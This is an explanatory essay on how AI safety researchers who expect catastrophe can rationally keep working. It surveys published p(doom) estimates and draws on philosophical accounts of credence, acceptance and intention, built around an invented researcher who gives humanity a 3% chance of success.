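# Acting as if success is possible while expecting AI catastrophe

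## Working on AI safety while expecting it to fail

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Much of it concerns superintelligence, AI that does not exist yet and would outperform people at practically every mental task. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and they might be unable to stop it. Researchers call the attempt to give AI systems the intended goals *alignment*.

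Some people who work on AI safety think their work will probably fail. They expect AI to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, yet they still do research, recruit students and lobby governments. Philosophers have long discussed the elements of this state of mind (belief, intention, hope and self-deception), but mostly in cases with lower stakes.

### Credence, odds and p(doom)

A credence is how confident a person is that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks humanity has a 3% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe has a credence of 0.03 that it will. Odds express the same confidence as the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so 3% becomes 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32.

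Expressing the chance of success as odds makes it easy to update when news arrives. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, a person multiplies the old odds by how many times more probable the news would be if success were coming than if failure were. Suppose two rival governments open talks on limiting AI, and such talks are twice as probable in a world headed for success. Odds of 3 to 97 become 6 to 97, so the chance of success nearly doubles, from 3% to about 5.8%, but remains small.

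P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the attendees for theirs. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction by the term, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Many give no date. Comparing two people's figures therefore may not show whether they agree.

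### People who stated low odds and kept working

The clearest cases come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Nate Soares left a software engineering job at Google to join it in 2014. The London Futurists podcast quotes his announcement that he would turn his skills "towards saving the universe". Also in 2014, according to a paraphrase in the *Financial Times*, he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

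A newspaper paraphrase is weak evidence. Around the same date, the *Financial Times* reported MIRI's then director as saying that only five people in the world worked on the problem, and he had to correct the story because he had meant five full-time equivalents. But the 5% fits what Soares has said since. His estimate of the chance of success rose to double digits for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It fell again when the politics soured and he decided that some key people there understood less than he had thought, but he stayed in the field throughout.

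It is hard to say how typical he is of his own institute. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a two-question survey sent in May 2021 to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including 17 at MIRI, where Bensinger also worked. The second question was how likely it is that the future will hold drastically less value than it could have, because AI systems fail to do, or to optimise for, what the people deploying them intended. The five respondents from MIRI answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger cited these figures again in 2022, when Yudkowsky's post about "death with dignity" had left readers unsure what MIRI as a whole believed.

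So only two of the five gave answers that correspond, even roughly, to a chance of success below 5%. The match is rough because the question did not mention extinction. One respondent complained that "drastically less" could describe a future far better than the present but short of what it might have been. The question also left out catastrophes in which an AI does exactly what its owners want. And with only five replies out of seventeen, the results may be skewed in either direction, since the most pessimistic people may have been more likely to answer or less. The figures show that some MIRI researchers were very pessimistic in 2021, but not what the typical researcher there thought.

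In December 2020, Soares said that a research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In early 2024, MIRI announced that it had changed its priorities during the previous year and would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. Its new main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than those leaders had expected. They still called such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other plan they knew of looked worse.

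Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) summarises the book as claiming that the present path will almost certainly end the species. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), by Torres, a philosopher sceptical of such arguments, cites Yudkowsky's probability of annihilation as above 95%. The book's title is a conditional, so a person's p(doom) also depends on how likely they think superintelligence is to be built. Someone who is 98% sure that it would kill everyone if built, and 60% sure that somebody will build it, has a p(doom) by this route of 0.98 × 0.6, or about 59%. Campaigning to stop it being built makes obvious sense on those numbers, but needs more explaining when the campaigner expects to fail, as MIRI's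 leaders did in 2024.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were still working on the problem at the book's first anniversary. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that they needed "all hands on deck".

The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of racing recklessly. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, echoed the concern and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. But Hubinger stayed in his job. According to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (*Financial Express*), he also said that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly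 on track to get one. He gave this as a personal view, and he is not as pessimistic as MIRI, since an estimate "above 10%" is compatible with thinking success likely.

### How far the odds are in dispute

Most people in the field give much lower figures than Yudkowsky. Across all 44 people who answered Bensinger, the median reply to the second question was 30% and the mean about 40%, with some answers as low as 2%. A parallel survey of the field asked about existential catastrophe due to AI, whatever the cause. Its median was 10%, even though the broader question should draw higher answers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

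AI researchers in general worry less. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* on a 2023 survey of them that the median answers to the questions about extinction were 5%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in that survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told *Scientific American* that many of the questions presupposed a doomer's perspective, and that some required respondents to assume someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task.

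Individuals spread out further still, partly because they answer different questions.

| Person | Stated figure | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom), no date given | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | above 95% | annihilation | Torres |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | p(doom), no date given | Scribner |
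| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | Torres |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | no number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Scribner |

Someone can also expect superintelligence soon without being sure that it will end in catastrophe. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years and that the companies' alignment plans might work, though compelling evidence is missing. Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, doubts the best-known scenarios of machine takeover. *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, in the *Free Press Journal*, reports that he finds it most plausible that AI would speed up humanity's own decline through job losses, misinformation and polarisation. The technology commentator Prakash Narayanan told Shapira,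 in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that his p(doom) for that date was "literally zero". However, he also gave a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by then, which many people would count as doom.

A 3% chance of success is a minority position even among people who work on AI safety for a living. Whether the estimate is correct is a question about AI, and answering it either way would not settle whether someone who believes the estimate can sensibly and decently keep working on AI safety.

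### Humanity's chances and one person's difference

Take an invented case: a researcher who privately gives humanity a 3% chance of avoiding AI catastrophe. Call her the 3% researcher. It is tempting to conclude from her number that her work is nearly pointless, but the number is about humanity, and the point of her work depends on a difference:

(chance of success if she does the work) − (chance of success if she does not)

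If a researcher puts humanity's chance of survival at 3%, her work can account for at most three percentage points of it. This limit hardly matters, because no single researcher could claim an effect near that size. If her work raises the chance by one in ten million, it saves 800 lives in expectation, given about eight billion people alive. The figure would be the same if humanity's chance were 50%.

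Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, applies this arithmetic to fellow mathematicians. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a calculation that doesn't use an estimate of p(doom). The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general claim ten years earlier, when he told Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, that some precautions make sense whether the risk is 1% or 80%: "The position is not sensitive to one's level of optimism."

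A 97% chance of failure can reduce the difference a person's work makes. Low odds often mean that many things must all go right, and the value of fixing one of them then depends on the rest. Suppose success needs a technical solution, which has a 50% chance, and enough political restraint to use it, which has a 6% chance given the solution. The chance of success is then 3%. Work that raises the technical chance to 60% raises the total to 3.6%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. If the political chance were 90%, the same work would raise the total from 45% to 54%, a gain of 9 points, or fifteen times as much. The technical work still helps when the odds are low, but political work may be a better choice.

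Both numbers are uncertain. Hinton, who estimates such probabilities himself, says of people who do so, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." Many of Bensinger's respondents said their answers were uncertain or unstable. A person's mood is also a poor guide to the probability they would give. When Galchen heard Hinton lecture in January 2024, he was cheerful and seemed certain that everything would go terribly wrong. Asked about safeguards, he replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six." Yet in 2026 he gave a probability of 10–20%.

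The researcher who gives success a 3% chance might get that figure by combining two pictures of AI. She is 80% confident in one on which success has a 1% chance, and gives 20% to a rival on which it has an 11% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. Nearly three quarters of the success she foresees falls in cases where her main picture is mistaken, so one good argument about which picture is right could change her estimate a lot. Her figure of one in ten million is even less well supported. It may even be negative, if her research ends up helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. She still has to act on her best estimate. Uncertainty can even be a reason to get involved. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

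### The 3% researcher's ordinary decisions

She has to choose between two projects. A theoretical programme would be useful in fifteen years, if the world lasts and governments slow AI down. A set of tests for current systems would help only a little, but soon, and in more of the futures she considers likely. She can't decide from her 3% estimate alone; she also has to ask in which futures each project would make a difference. If she picks the theoretical programme, she will spend years planning for a future she does not expect, and she may gradually come to believe it will happen.

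She also has to decide how much to pay into her pension. Her own efforts barely affect whether she lives to draw the money, so only her forecast matters to this decision. Her 3% figure has no date attached, and the catastrophe might come after she retires, so her chance of drawing the pension may be higher than 3%. But if she thinks the catastrophe will probably come within fifteen years and still pays in the maximum, a colleague could fairly ask whether she believes what she says.

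Suppose a safety researcher expects her work to fail, and a graduate with a place at medical school applies for a job on her team. She wants to hire him and is good at conveying enthusiasm, which he could easily mistake for a belief that the work will succeed. Later, a minister asks her whether a measure she proposes will work. She thinks the answer is "probably not, but I know of nothing better", but the minister may drop the measure on hearing that. She also believes "it can be done", and the minister would prefer that answer.

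In all four cases she can truthfully say that success is possible, but how much she or the other person takes "possible" to imply varies.

Her case raises three questions. Can she rationally plan for, intend and work towards an outcome she thinks will not happen? Can a person do this for decades without becoming more confident because they are working hard, or working less because they expect to fail? And is she being honest with the graduate, the minister and herself? People who are not pessimists can also deceive themselves. Gowers admits that part of him had resisted thinking about extinction risk at all, for fear of the moral responsibilities he would then have to face.

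## Belief, credence and acceptance

If the 3% researcher chooses the theoretical programme, she will plan on the assumption that governments slow AI down, though she thinks this is unlikely. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance and distinguish it from belief.

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes belief, the disposition to feel that a proposition is true, from acceptance, a policy of using the proposition as a premise for deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true. Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) repeats Cohen's example of a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that a client is not guilty, without believing it.

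Michael Bratman (1992) came to a similar view in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* by asking what guides people's practical reasoning. He treats a person's beliefs as the default background to her plans. She may adjust that background in a particular context by taking for granted something she does not believe or setting aside something she does believe. She can reasonably refuse to take the same thing for granted in another context, even if it is just as relevant there.

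In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston says that someone who believes a claim will tend to say yes when asked about it, draw conclusions from it, act on it and be surprised if it turns out false. It will also tend to strike her as true when she considers it. Alston thinks someone who accepts a claim has all of these tendencies except the last. The 3% researcher doesn't seem likely to be surprised, though. She would have to change her plan if governments raced ahead, but she would have expected them to do so.

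### Why nobody can simply decide to believe

Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, mentions an athlete who might perform better if she believed she would win against the odds. The 3% researcher might likewise do better work if she thought success likely. But according to Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance without Belief*, people can't believe things at will. He would raise his arm if offered a thousand dollars, but he can no more choose what to believe than what to see.

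David Hume thought it was just a fact about human beings that they can't believe things at will, much as they can't control hiccups at will. Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 paper, "Deciding to Believe", that it follows from what belief is. *Deciding to Believe without Self-Deception* restates his reasoning. To believe something is to believe that it is true. If a person could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this. Suppose the researcher wills herself to believe that humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60%. She would know that she held this view because it helped her work, and that she would hold it whatever the facts were. She therefore couldn't regard it as her view of the facts, so it wouldn't be a belief.

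Critics dispute the last step. People who could will a belief and then immediately forget doing so could easily regard it as true. And some actual believers seem to know that they are disregarding the evidence but still believe. Neither objection helps the researcher much, because she would have to either forget why she held the belief or hold it knowing that her evidence did not support it, and the second is self-deception or close to it.

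She could also do this indirectly, by reading only optimists or avoiding her more pessimistic colleagues. Soter thinks such methods are slow, may fail, and are suspect even when they work.

A person can accept a premise directly, by deciding to, but there are limits. Lennertz says he could not accept that gravity doesn't apply to him, since he could not reason and act on that premise. Alston imagines the captain of a defensive American football team who accepts that the other side will run straight up the middle. This is the captain's best guess, though he isn't sure of it. Alston says the captain could not have accepted that the quarterback would turn round and run the wrong way. On that view, people can accept only possibilities they take seriously, so someone who thinks success is 97% unlikely may not be able to accept it as a premise.

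### Degrees, contexts and purposes

Belief comes in degrees, which credences measure. Cohen treats acceptance as all or nothing, while Mosterín allows for degrees of both belief and acceptance. Someone who accepts an ordinary premise sets aside her doubt about it, and the combined doubt grows with each premise she accepts. Suppose the researcher's plan depends on five premises, and she thinks each has an even chance of being true, independently of the others. She considers none of them improbable, but the chance that all five are true is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%.

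Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* gives a reason why she cannot dismiss this. If believing a claim requires a credence above 90%, someone can believe each of two independent claims at 94% without believing both together, since the chance of both is only about 88%. But Dellsén argues that when people treat propositions as given in order to understand something, the propositions must be consistent, and people must be prepared to treat whatever follows from them as given too. Planning seems to require the same, so someone who accepts five premises has also accepted that all five are true together.

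A person's beliefs also stay the same from one context to another, while the premises they accept can change with the task. Soter remarks how odd it would be to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun. In Mosterín's example of acceptance, an engineer designing a toll bridge doesn't know how much traffic it will carry, so he accepts an unrealistically high figure to make sure the bridge won't collapse. The financial manager accepts an unrealistically low one to make sure the company won't go bankrupt. The same person can even do both jobs and be perfectly rational, as long as he doesn't use both figures in one calculation.

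The reason for choosing each figure is the consequences of a mistake, which are not evidence about traffic. Practical reasons like this can justify accepting something, but not believing it. But Soter describes the decision to accept something as a trade-off between a person's evidence and her practical or moral aims, neither of which settles it alone.

### Supposition, pretence and scientific theories

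Someone can suppose for the sake of argument that governments will slow AI down and only work out what would follow, whereas accepting it means planning the next two years around it. Lennertz separates acceptance from imagination in the same way. He can imagine surviving without breathing, but he isn't prepared to act on it.

Pretence involves action, but Mosterín compares someone who pretends to a stage actor, because she conceals how she is really disposed to behave. A researcher who shows a funder a long-term plan she doesn't intend to follow is pretending. If she follows the plan when nobody is watching, she accepts its premises. Alston also recognises the working assumption, which is weaker than acceptance. His football captain has to line up his players somehow, and could act on a guess without accepting it as a fact. Much of what the 3% researcher does may rest only on working assumptions.

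The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" in a different sense. According to Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, van Fraassen holds that to accept a scientific theory is to believe that it is right about everything observable and to commit oneself to research that uses its concepts. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons in this sense and stay agnostic about whether electrons exist. This sense does not help the 3% researcher, because humanity's survival is observable, so she would have to believe "we will succeed" in order to accept it.

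### Accepting what is probably false

Paglieri quotes three of Bratman's cases. A man planning a construction project takes for granted that every subcontractor will charge the top of the estimated range, to see whether he can afford to do all the work at once. Another man's close friend faces a terrible accusation, on strong evidence. The man assumes his friend is innocent when planning a dinner party, though he thinks he should not assume this as a juror. A soldier in a war zone writes a letter saying he doubts he will live through the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield assuming he will be there.

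A premise can be reasonable in such cases even when it is very improbable. Suppose each of the builder's five subcontractors has a one-in-ten chance of charging the top price. If their prices are independent, the chance that all five charge it is 1 in 100,000, far below 3%. It is still sensible for him to assume they all will, because if he is wrong, he has money left over. Accepting that humanity will succeed is more dangerous for the 3% researcher, because if she is wrong, she has neglected whatever would have helped in a world that was going badly. If she were as cautious as the builder, she would plan for failure.

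Loyalty doesn't help her much either. The host owes something to his friend, and a mistaken dinner invitation does little harm. The researcher is closer to the juror, because humanity's survival is at stake.

The soldier's case is the closest to hers. His plan for the tour is useful only if he is alive, so he loses little by ignoring the possibility that he will be dead, and he has already written the letter. This reasoning works at any odds, including 3%, and Philip Pettit has analysed hope along similar lines. But it applies only to plans that depend on his survival, not to decisions that affect it. A soldier would be foolish to take his survival for granted when deciding whether to wear a helmet. Much of the 3% researcher's work consists of decisions like that one, since she is trying to affect whether humanity survives.

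Some philosophers, including Renée Jorgensen, whose account Soter discusses, hold that nobody can accept a claim while thinking it false. Soter disagrees. She holds that people can prevent a belief from guiding their reasoning and reason from its opposite instead, but she leaves open whether doing so is rational.

### What the 3% researcher could accept

Suppose someone who expects catastrophe accepts "we will succeed" as a premise when choosing between projects. Her choice depends on how much each project would raise the chance of success. But if she takes success as given, its chance is 100% whatever she does, so no project can raise it. The premise she adopted to keep herself working then removes her reason to work. She may reply that she means "we will succeed if we all do our part", but she can't work out from that which part is hers.

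She can also go wrong by accepting a smaller premise. Suppose again that the technical chance is 50% and the political chance 6%. The project that raises the technical chance to 60% adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while one that raises the political chance to 9% adds 1.5. If she accepts that governments will show restraint, the technical project seems to add 10 points and the political one nothing, so she picks the worse project.

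"This problem is solvable" is a safer premise, for the same reason as in the soldier's case. Once she has chosen a technical problem, she gains little from planning her week around the chance that it has no solution. She should drop the premise when she decides whether to take on the problem and whether to give it up. She might also drop it occasionally while working on the problem, because a proof that no solution exists could be very useful to people who are relying on a solution. Mosterín notes that people can accept the opposite of what they believe in order to test the belief. She could spend a month working from the premise that the problem is unsolvable and see how far she gets.

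She already believes that her work could matter. Alston sees no point in accepting what one firmly believes, because the believer already has everything acceptance would add, but he thinks deliberate acceptance can support a weak belief. That may help her on a bad morning. Still, her work "could matter" even if it can raise humanity's chance by at most one in ten million, and the same is true of most projects she might choose. The premise can therefore motivate her to work, but it doesn't help her decide what to work on.

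She could also accept a single probability. Lennertz discusses people whose credence is a range, such as 10–80% for rain tomorrow. A range may not give a bet a single expected value, so he proposes that they accept one probability for the purpose of the decision, usually one inside the range. If the researcher doesn't trust the weights she gave her two pictures of AI, she has only a range from 1% to 11%, and on Lennertz's view she may plan on 10%.

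She may not change the number to suit each step. Lennertz takes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which the person with the 10–80% credence gets two offers in quick succession:

- Bet A pays $15 if tomorrow is dry and costs $10 if it rains.
- Bet B pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if tomorrow is dry.

Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But suppose she accepts an 80% chance of rain when she considers bet A, so she expects to lose $5 on it and refuses. If she switches to 10% for bet B, she expects to lose $7.50 and refuses that too, giving up the guaranteed $5. The researcher could make the same mistake by rejecting the long-term theory because the odds are only 1%, then rejecting tests of current systems because the odds are as good as 11%. Lennertz calls such switching irrational within a single inquiry, though he allows it between different ones.

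Lennertz also allows accepting some numbers from outside the range. Someone has lost her keys and gives a 1–5% chance that they are in her office. Her partner refuses to help look unless she accepts that the chance is 25%. The help may be crucial, so Lennertz thinks it rational to agree. A pessimist is in a similar position if her best colleague won't join any plan that assumes less than a 25% chance of success. Agreeing does little harm if the number only gets them started, but it does harm once they use it to compare projects. While the chance of political restraint stays at 6%, no technical progress can lift the overall chance of success above 6%, so a plan that assumes 25% must assume better politics than she expects. Assuming a 50% chance of restraint brings the total to 25%. The technical project then seems to add 5 points, while raising the chance of restraint by three points still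 adds only 1.5, so she again picks the worse project.

With her pension, however, a hopeful premise can be the cautious one. Mosterín describes deciding about an insurance policy that will pay him from the age of 70 until he dies. He accepts that he will live to 80 and does the sums on that basis, without believing that he will die at 80. The researcher can accept in the same way that the world will last. If she is wrong, she has given up some comfort now for money she never spends, but if she doesn't save and the world does last, she could be poor for decades. So a colleague can't conclude from her contributions that she is lying about her 3%. But this reasoning only supports saving enough to avoid poverty. To justify paying in the maximum, she has to go back to her actual odds.

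She has the least freedom with the minister, who needs her credence to choose between her measure and others. She may have accepted a higher number to keep up her morale or to keep a colleague, but neither is a reason for the minister to rely on it. They can still reason together from a premise if both know it is only a premise, for instance by asking how many inspectors a treaty would need if it held. Telling the minister that the treaty will hold, when she only accepts that it will, may also be dishonest.

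### Whether acceptance is anything more than belief and desire

The researcher's beliefs and goals explain her pension decision without any appeal to acceptance. She believes she might reach old age, and she badly wants not to be poor if she does. Paglieri explains Bratman's cases in the same way. The builder thinks top prices are unlikely but possible, and he fears bankruptcy. The host isn't certain of his friend's guilt and wants to be loyal. The soldier is convinced that giving in to despair would stop him doing his duty. Since beliefs and goals explain all three cases, Paglieri sees no need for a further basic attitude. He also finds it unnatural to say that the builder accepts that costs will skyrocket, when the builder is simply refusing to run the risk.

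Paglieri would use "accept" only for being ready to act on a claim when certain conditions hold. The host, for example, is always ready to treat an accused friend as innocent on social occasions. He is still disposed to do so while he sits on a jury, but a trial isn't a social occasion. To believe a claim is to be ready to act on it under any conditions. That definition of belief seems too strong, since most drivers believe they will get home safely and still fasten their seat belts.

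Lennertz's cases are harder to reduce to belief and desire. Two people can share the same 10–80% credence about rain and the same liking for money, yet one takes bet A and the other refuses it. Their beliefs and desires don't explain the difference, so what each of them accepts must explain it. Soter adds that acceptance takes mental effort that belief does not. Someone who believes a claim draws the usual conclusions without trying, while someone who accepts it without believing it has to notice when her actual belief is affecting her reasoning and block it.

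Paglieri is still persuasive about cases of caution, and his analysis gives the 3% researcher a useful check. Before accepting a premise, she can ask which of her beliefs and aims would justify acting on it. They justify saving for a modest pension, but they don't justify choosing projects on the premise that humanity will succeed, even if she calls that premise "accepted".

### How premises leak between contexts

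The researcher may struggle to keep to even a well-chosen premise in the context she chose it for. Soter models acceptance on the way people control their emotions. People who hide anger or disgust have to monitor themselves, and the effort makes them worse at other demanding tasks. If acceptance works like this, her 3% credence will start to influence her again when she is tired or distracted, even in the middle of a plan that ignores it. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments concern emotions and Soter argues by analogy. But Mosterín gives a familiar example of a belief that persists after someone rejects it, in which a person has decided that 13 is a number like any other and still avoids rooms with that number.

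An influence in the other direction, from acceptance to belief, would be worse for her. Soter points out that accepting a claim for a long time may change someone's beliefs unintentionally, because it affects what she pays attention to and which evidence she gathers. A researcher who spends ten years preparing for a slowdown will probably read more about treaties than about new data centres, and talk mostly to people who share the premise. She might end the decade sincerely reporting a 20% chance of success. Some of the rise may be justified by what she has learned, but it would be hard for anyone to say how much. A tired pessimist would also be tempted to try to believe the claim she accepts, since Soter suggests that this may be easier for someone who expects to accept it for years and in every context.

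It is also hard to say where one context ends and another begins. Lennertz thinks each inquiry is its own context, even when two inquiries happen close together. A student may use Newton's laws in a mechanics class at noon and Einstein's in a cosmology class at one, but shouldn't switch between them within a single problem. The researcher's conversation with the graduate who has a place at medical school is harder to divide into separate inquiries. She is discussing a project that takes the next fifteen years for granted, while he is deciding whether to give up medicine and needs her forecast for that. He may end up basing his decision on a premise she adopted only for the sake of the project.

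One remedy is to accept a claim only in a narrow context. Soter finds it fairly easy to accept that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch. It is much harder for a parent to accept what his child says while believing that the child is lying about something important, because the belief bears on so much of their life together. Similarly, a researcher can accept "this problem is solvable" only at work, but accepting "we will succeed" would affect the rest of her life too. Another remedy is to divide the work between people, as the bridge company does when one employee plans for heavy traffic and another for light. A research group could ask someone outside the project to keep its forecast. Some AI researchers have proposed deliberately compartmentalizing their own thinking. The researcher could also copy the soldier, who wrote his letter before he made his plans, by writing down her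 credence and her reasons before she starts. This wouldn't stop her beliefs from drifting, but she could check a year later how far they had moved.

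## Intending and trying when success is unlikely

After the 3% researcher writes down her credence, she still has to say what she is working for. She could say "I intend to finish these tests by March" without surprising anyone, while "I intend to save humanity, but I expect we will all die" sounds almost like a contradiction. Even the much milder "I intend to do A, but I might not do it" struck the philosopher Paul Grice as peculiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) notes that this oddity is easy to explain if an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do.

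### Whether intending requires belief

In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark distinguishes two versions of the idea that intending to do something involves believing you will do it. David Velleman identifies an intention with a belief about what one will do. Grice held only that anyone who intends to do something also believes she will do it. Gilbert Harman argued for the same requirement based on how people plan. Someone who intends to be in London on Friday goes on to book a hotel there, which makes sense if she believes she will be in London. People also announce intentions in the same words as forecasts ("I'm going to quit"), and Yudkowsky has written about plans that feel like predictions.

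If intending to do something requires believing that you will do it, the 3% researcher can't intend to save humanity. Donald Davidson offered a counterexample. A man tries to make ten carbon copies at once, doubting that he is pressing hard enough to reach the bottom sheet, and all ten come out. He seems to have made ten copies intentionally, since he was trying to and his effort produced them. If people intend whatever they do intentionally, he intended to make ten copies without believing that he would.

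A defender of the belief requirement can reject that last "if" and say that the man intended only to press hard. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) therefore adds a case that doesn't depend on it. A cyclist plans to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that he tends to go onto automatic pilot and may well ride straight past. He still plans to stop, though he believes neither that he will nor that he won't.

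A weaker requirement would be that a person must think success more likely than not. This would still exclude the 3% researcher, and Bratman has a separate objection to it. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of finishing a paper this month and an independent 60% chance of finishing a grant application. The weaker requirement would let her intend to finish each one but not to finish both, because the chance of finishing both is only 36%. Intentions are useful largely because people can combine them into plans, and this requirement would stop her from combining these two.

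### Bratman's rule and the video game

Bratman replaces the belief requirement with a consistency rule, under which a person should be able to carry out everything she intends while everything she believes is true. The cyclist satisfies this rule because he has no belief either way about whether he will stop. Bratman allows that someone who believes she will fail might still have the intention, but he thinks she would be irrational for breaking the rule, other things being equal.

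The 3% researcher could try to satisfy the rule on a technicality, by reporting a 97% chance that humanity will fail but refusing to say flatly that it will. People who hold a lottery ticket often refuse to say flatly that it will lose, even though their odds are far worse than 3%. But intentions are supposed to give people something to plan around, and she would be planning around an event she thinks very unlikely. Intending that something happens also normally means intending to bring it about, and she puts the chance that her work makes the difference between survival and extinction at one in ten million, far below 3%.

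Bratman's video game suggests a better description of what she is doing. He builds the case up in three steps:

1. A skilled player tries to guide a missile into a target. The game is hard and he doubts he will manage it, but he does. He hit the target intentionally.
2. He is ambidextrous, so he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hit target 1 intentionally.
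3. He now knows that he can't hit both targets, because the machines shut down if both are about to be hit. There is a reward for hitting either. He again plays both games, and hits target 1.

Playing both games in the third case is sensible. Suppose each shot has a 10% chance of hitting, independently of the other, and playing with both hands doesn't spoil his aim. His chance of the reward is 10% if he plays one game and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, if he plays both. Trying for both is better whenever each shot is more likely to miss than to hit.

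If the player intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2, since he tried equally hard for both. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so his intentions would have been inconsistent and he would have been irrational. Bratman thinks the player obviously wasn't irrational, and concludes that he intended to hit neither target. The player intended to *try* to hit each, and he hit target 1 intentionally without having intended to hit it.

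Someone might object that the player intended only to hit one target or the other, and that this is all he did intentionally. Bratman replies that this would be true of someone who fired a single shot at two targets close together, but this player watched target 1 and corrected his aim at it separately from target 2.

The 3% researcher may be in the player's position. Suppose her 3% consists of a 2% chance that governments permanently ban superintelligence and a 1% chance that somebody builds it safely. The two exclude each other, because if the ban holds, nobody builds it. She can still spend her mornings advising the campaign for a ban and her afternoons on technical research. She intends to do both kinds of work, and both are well within her power. She *aims* at humanity's survival, in the sense that she wants it, chooses her work for its sake and changes course when something else would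 serve it better.

Whether a researcher intends survival or only aims at it affects her other plans. Someone who intends to move to London shouldn't renew her lease in Paris, but someone who has only applied for a job in London can renew it without inconsistency. A researcher who only aims at survival can likewise save for her old age and also take a long holiday this year in case she doesn't live that long.

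According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that Bratman ends up with too many states that resemble intention. An alternative is that the player does intend to hit each target, and the rule of consistency is only a presumption that a good enough reason can outweigh. If so, the 3% researcher might be entitled to intend humanity's survival despite her own forecast. Bratman answers that the player has no such reason, because trying gets him everything that intending would. He allows an exception for people whose character prevents them from pursuing a goal properly unless they intend to reach it. Some researchers may well be like that, and would start to put in less effort if they told themselves they were only trying.

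### Plans with a fallback

Richard Holton would say that the researcher partially intends each of her two routes. He models partial intention on partial belief, so a person can partially intend each of two competing plans without contradicting herself, just as she can be 50% confident of rain and 50% confident of a dry day. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he also holds that intending to do something requires at most a partial belief that one will do it.

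*A Preface Paradox for Intention* treats the strength of a partial intention as the degree to which a person has the dispositions that go with a full one, and argues that these strengths should obey the laws of probability. Under those laws, if the researcher's intention to secure a ban had a strength of 0.7, the strength of her intention to help build a safe superintelligence could be at most 0.3.

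People with a fallback plan start on it before the first plan has failed, and they avoid commitments that would rule out either one. Partial intentions fit this behaviour. Critics reply that ordinary intentions to try each plan explain it too, and that Holton hasn't said clearly enough what a partial intention is. The 3% researcher doesn't need to settle this dispute, since both views allow her to work on both routes, though neither gives her a fallback if both fail.

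### Marušić on what is up to us

Even if it is rational for her to start work, she may wonder whether she will last. Suppose that 40% of people who enter the field leave within ten years, and that she has no reason to think she is different. Can she sincerely resolve to stay, and believe that she will?

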